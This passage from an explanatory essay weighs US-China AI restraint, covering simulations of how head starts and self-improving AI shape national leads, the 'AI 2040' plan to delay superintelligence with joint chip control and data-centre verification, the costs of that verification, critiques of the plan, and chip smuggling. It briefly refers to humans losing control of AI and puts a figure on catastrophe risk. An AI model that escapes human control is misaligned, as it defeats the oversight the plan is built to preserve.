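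Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The table shows the results after 20 years for economies in which investment responds quickly.

| Length of head start | Rival on course to catch up | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
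| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the rival could catch up. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. About 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps involved self-improving AI.

These percentages depend heavily on the values Sytsma allowed, so they are not forecasts. The number for self-improvement ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, and anything above zero means that better AI speeds up its own progress. More than 60 percent of the simulations therefore assumed self-improvement from the start. The model also leaves out accidents and loss of control.

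The results still suggest that how much a country loses by holding back, compared with its rivals, depends on whether AI improves itself. If it does, letting a rival get a few months ahead could be ruinous, whereas otherwise a country might recover from a much longer delay. A joint ban on automated AI research could therefore make other limits less risky to accept, by removing the main way a short lead becomes permanent, but it would also be the limit countries were most tempted to break in secret.

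A country that fell behind would have to respond quickly. Sytsma tested what happened if it waited until the leader was five times richer and then tried to slow the leader down, for example by restricting its supply of chips. The strongest version of this response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent with it.

### A plan for superintelligence in 2040

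In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes in detail how the two governments do this, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

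Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains the deal. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's. They agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe, extending the pause if the work takes longer than expected.

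*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes three more features that would reduce the relative cost. AI developers publish their research methods, so nobody can build up a secret lead. Companies in several countries may catch up with the leaders. And if the deal collapses, each side can disable the data centres the other has built since it began. According to the summary, the rival could hold a kill switch, or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

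This would make Tan's last-minute sprint less rewarding, because the country that broke away would lose much of its computing power. But it creates the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. In the plan's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so AI does most of the work. A rival that could switch off the data centres could then wreck the economy, and might be tempted to do so first.

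### What checking would cost

The plan estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. According to the Carnegie Endowment, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide. At those rates, monitoring all of them would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, less than Anthropic earns in a quarter.

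Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives a similar estimate for devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

Governments can check computing power more easily than software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is measurable and that few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. Inspectors could soon verify how much computing power a company has, roughly where it is, and whether the company uses it to train models or to run them.

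Some designs are meant to do this without exposing secrets. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, taps record what the chips do, and inspectors check a random sample of the records. The design keeps business secrets and customers' data from the inspecting side. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a version that does not need a chip both sides trust. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

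AI verification technology is at an early stage. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a paper from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports that engineers have built prototypes of network taps and of a simpler device that slows traffic between chips. Slowing this traffic hampers training AI models more than serving them to customers. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the necessary equipment will probably take one or two years to prepare.

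These designs could make Coe and Vaynman's trade-off mild inside a declared data centre. They don't help inspectors find a hidden one, and that search might extend to military bases. The plan estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips can be traced, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It does not delay superintelligence for fifty years, partly because of that risk and partly because arms agreements seldom last. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the Iran nuclear deal, which barely survived two years.

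### Fast growth and long odds

Even with the slowdown in the plan, economic output grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33, and governments later have to stop it from more than doubling in a year. Sytsma's earlier simulations of a world with AI agents averaged 5.8 percent growth, so the plan's figures depend on far more optimistic assumptions about what AI can do.

Rapid growth would make restraint bearable, but people could still lose a lot by waiting. If superintelligence arrived safely in 2030, waiting until 2040 would give up ten years of its benefits, including the medical advances central to Bostrom's argument. This loss assumes that a race would end safely, but Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions people would more likely than not lose control of AI. Even under the plan, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. If both guesses are roughly right, the plan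 would reduce the danger enough to justify a very large sacrifice.

The authors give their plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Critics doubt the plan's politics more than its engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification cannot settle who keeps the lead. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment.

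Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would suit China because it is losing the race, and that the American government would agree to one because it could not otherwise control a dangerous race. This explains China's interest better than America's. In the two-country example, the United States would accept a tie only if it valued the reduction in danger more than its lead. In the plan's story, a series of alarming events persuades it to accept one. Tan is more pessimistic and expects the race to continue after limited disasters, because the winner would still take everything.

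Another critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, argues that the plan contains only half of a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what computers are doing, but two governments that can see everything may still disagree about whether a new model is safe enough to allow. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government that believed in superintelligence might take over the AI companies, which the plan leaves in private hands.

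Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, the United States would lose less by holding back alone than the usual picture of a race implies.

### Models cross borders more easily than chips

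How quickly rivals could catch up depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight models are an estimated four to seven months behind the leading closed models. If American companies stopped improving their models and foreign developers of open models kept their current pace, the lead would disappear within seven months. If losing access to American discoveries halved their pace, catching up would take eight to fourteen months.

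Leakage raises the cost of some limits more than others. Refusing to help with biological weapons still costs a company almost nothing, though it prevents less harm if an attacker can use an open model instead. A limit on programming agents would drive paying customers to open models.

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans reduced leakage partly because CFCs are physical goods, which customs officers can stop at a port. A model's weights are a file that people can copy across a border at almost no cost. Customs officers also couldn't tell whether a banned AI had helped to write an imported program. A factory outside the treaty had to keep making CFCs to keep selling them, but a developer only has to publish a model once.

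Chips are a closer counterpart to CFCs. They are physical, and few factories can make the best ones. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But chips are small and valuable, which makes them easy to smuggle. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power.

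The plan allows for the possibility of a secret project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, which is less than the central estimate of what smugglers had already delivered. Its estimate of how many chips governments could trace could still be right, because smuggled chips may sit in large data centres that a cooperative Chinese government would declare, but the plan depends heavily on that cooperation.

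Montreal's trade measures also gave outsiders a reason to join, because countries that accepted the limits could trade freely again. Export controls that only deny chips give a rival a reason to make its own, and the resulting innovation weakens the controls. The plan is closer to Montreal because it offers countries that follow the rules data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. This offer could attract countries that cannot make advanced chips. It would have less influence over China, which has its own chip designers and factories and would need other reasons to join.
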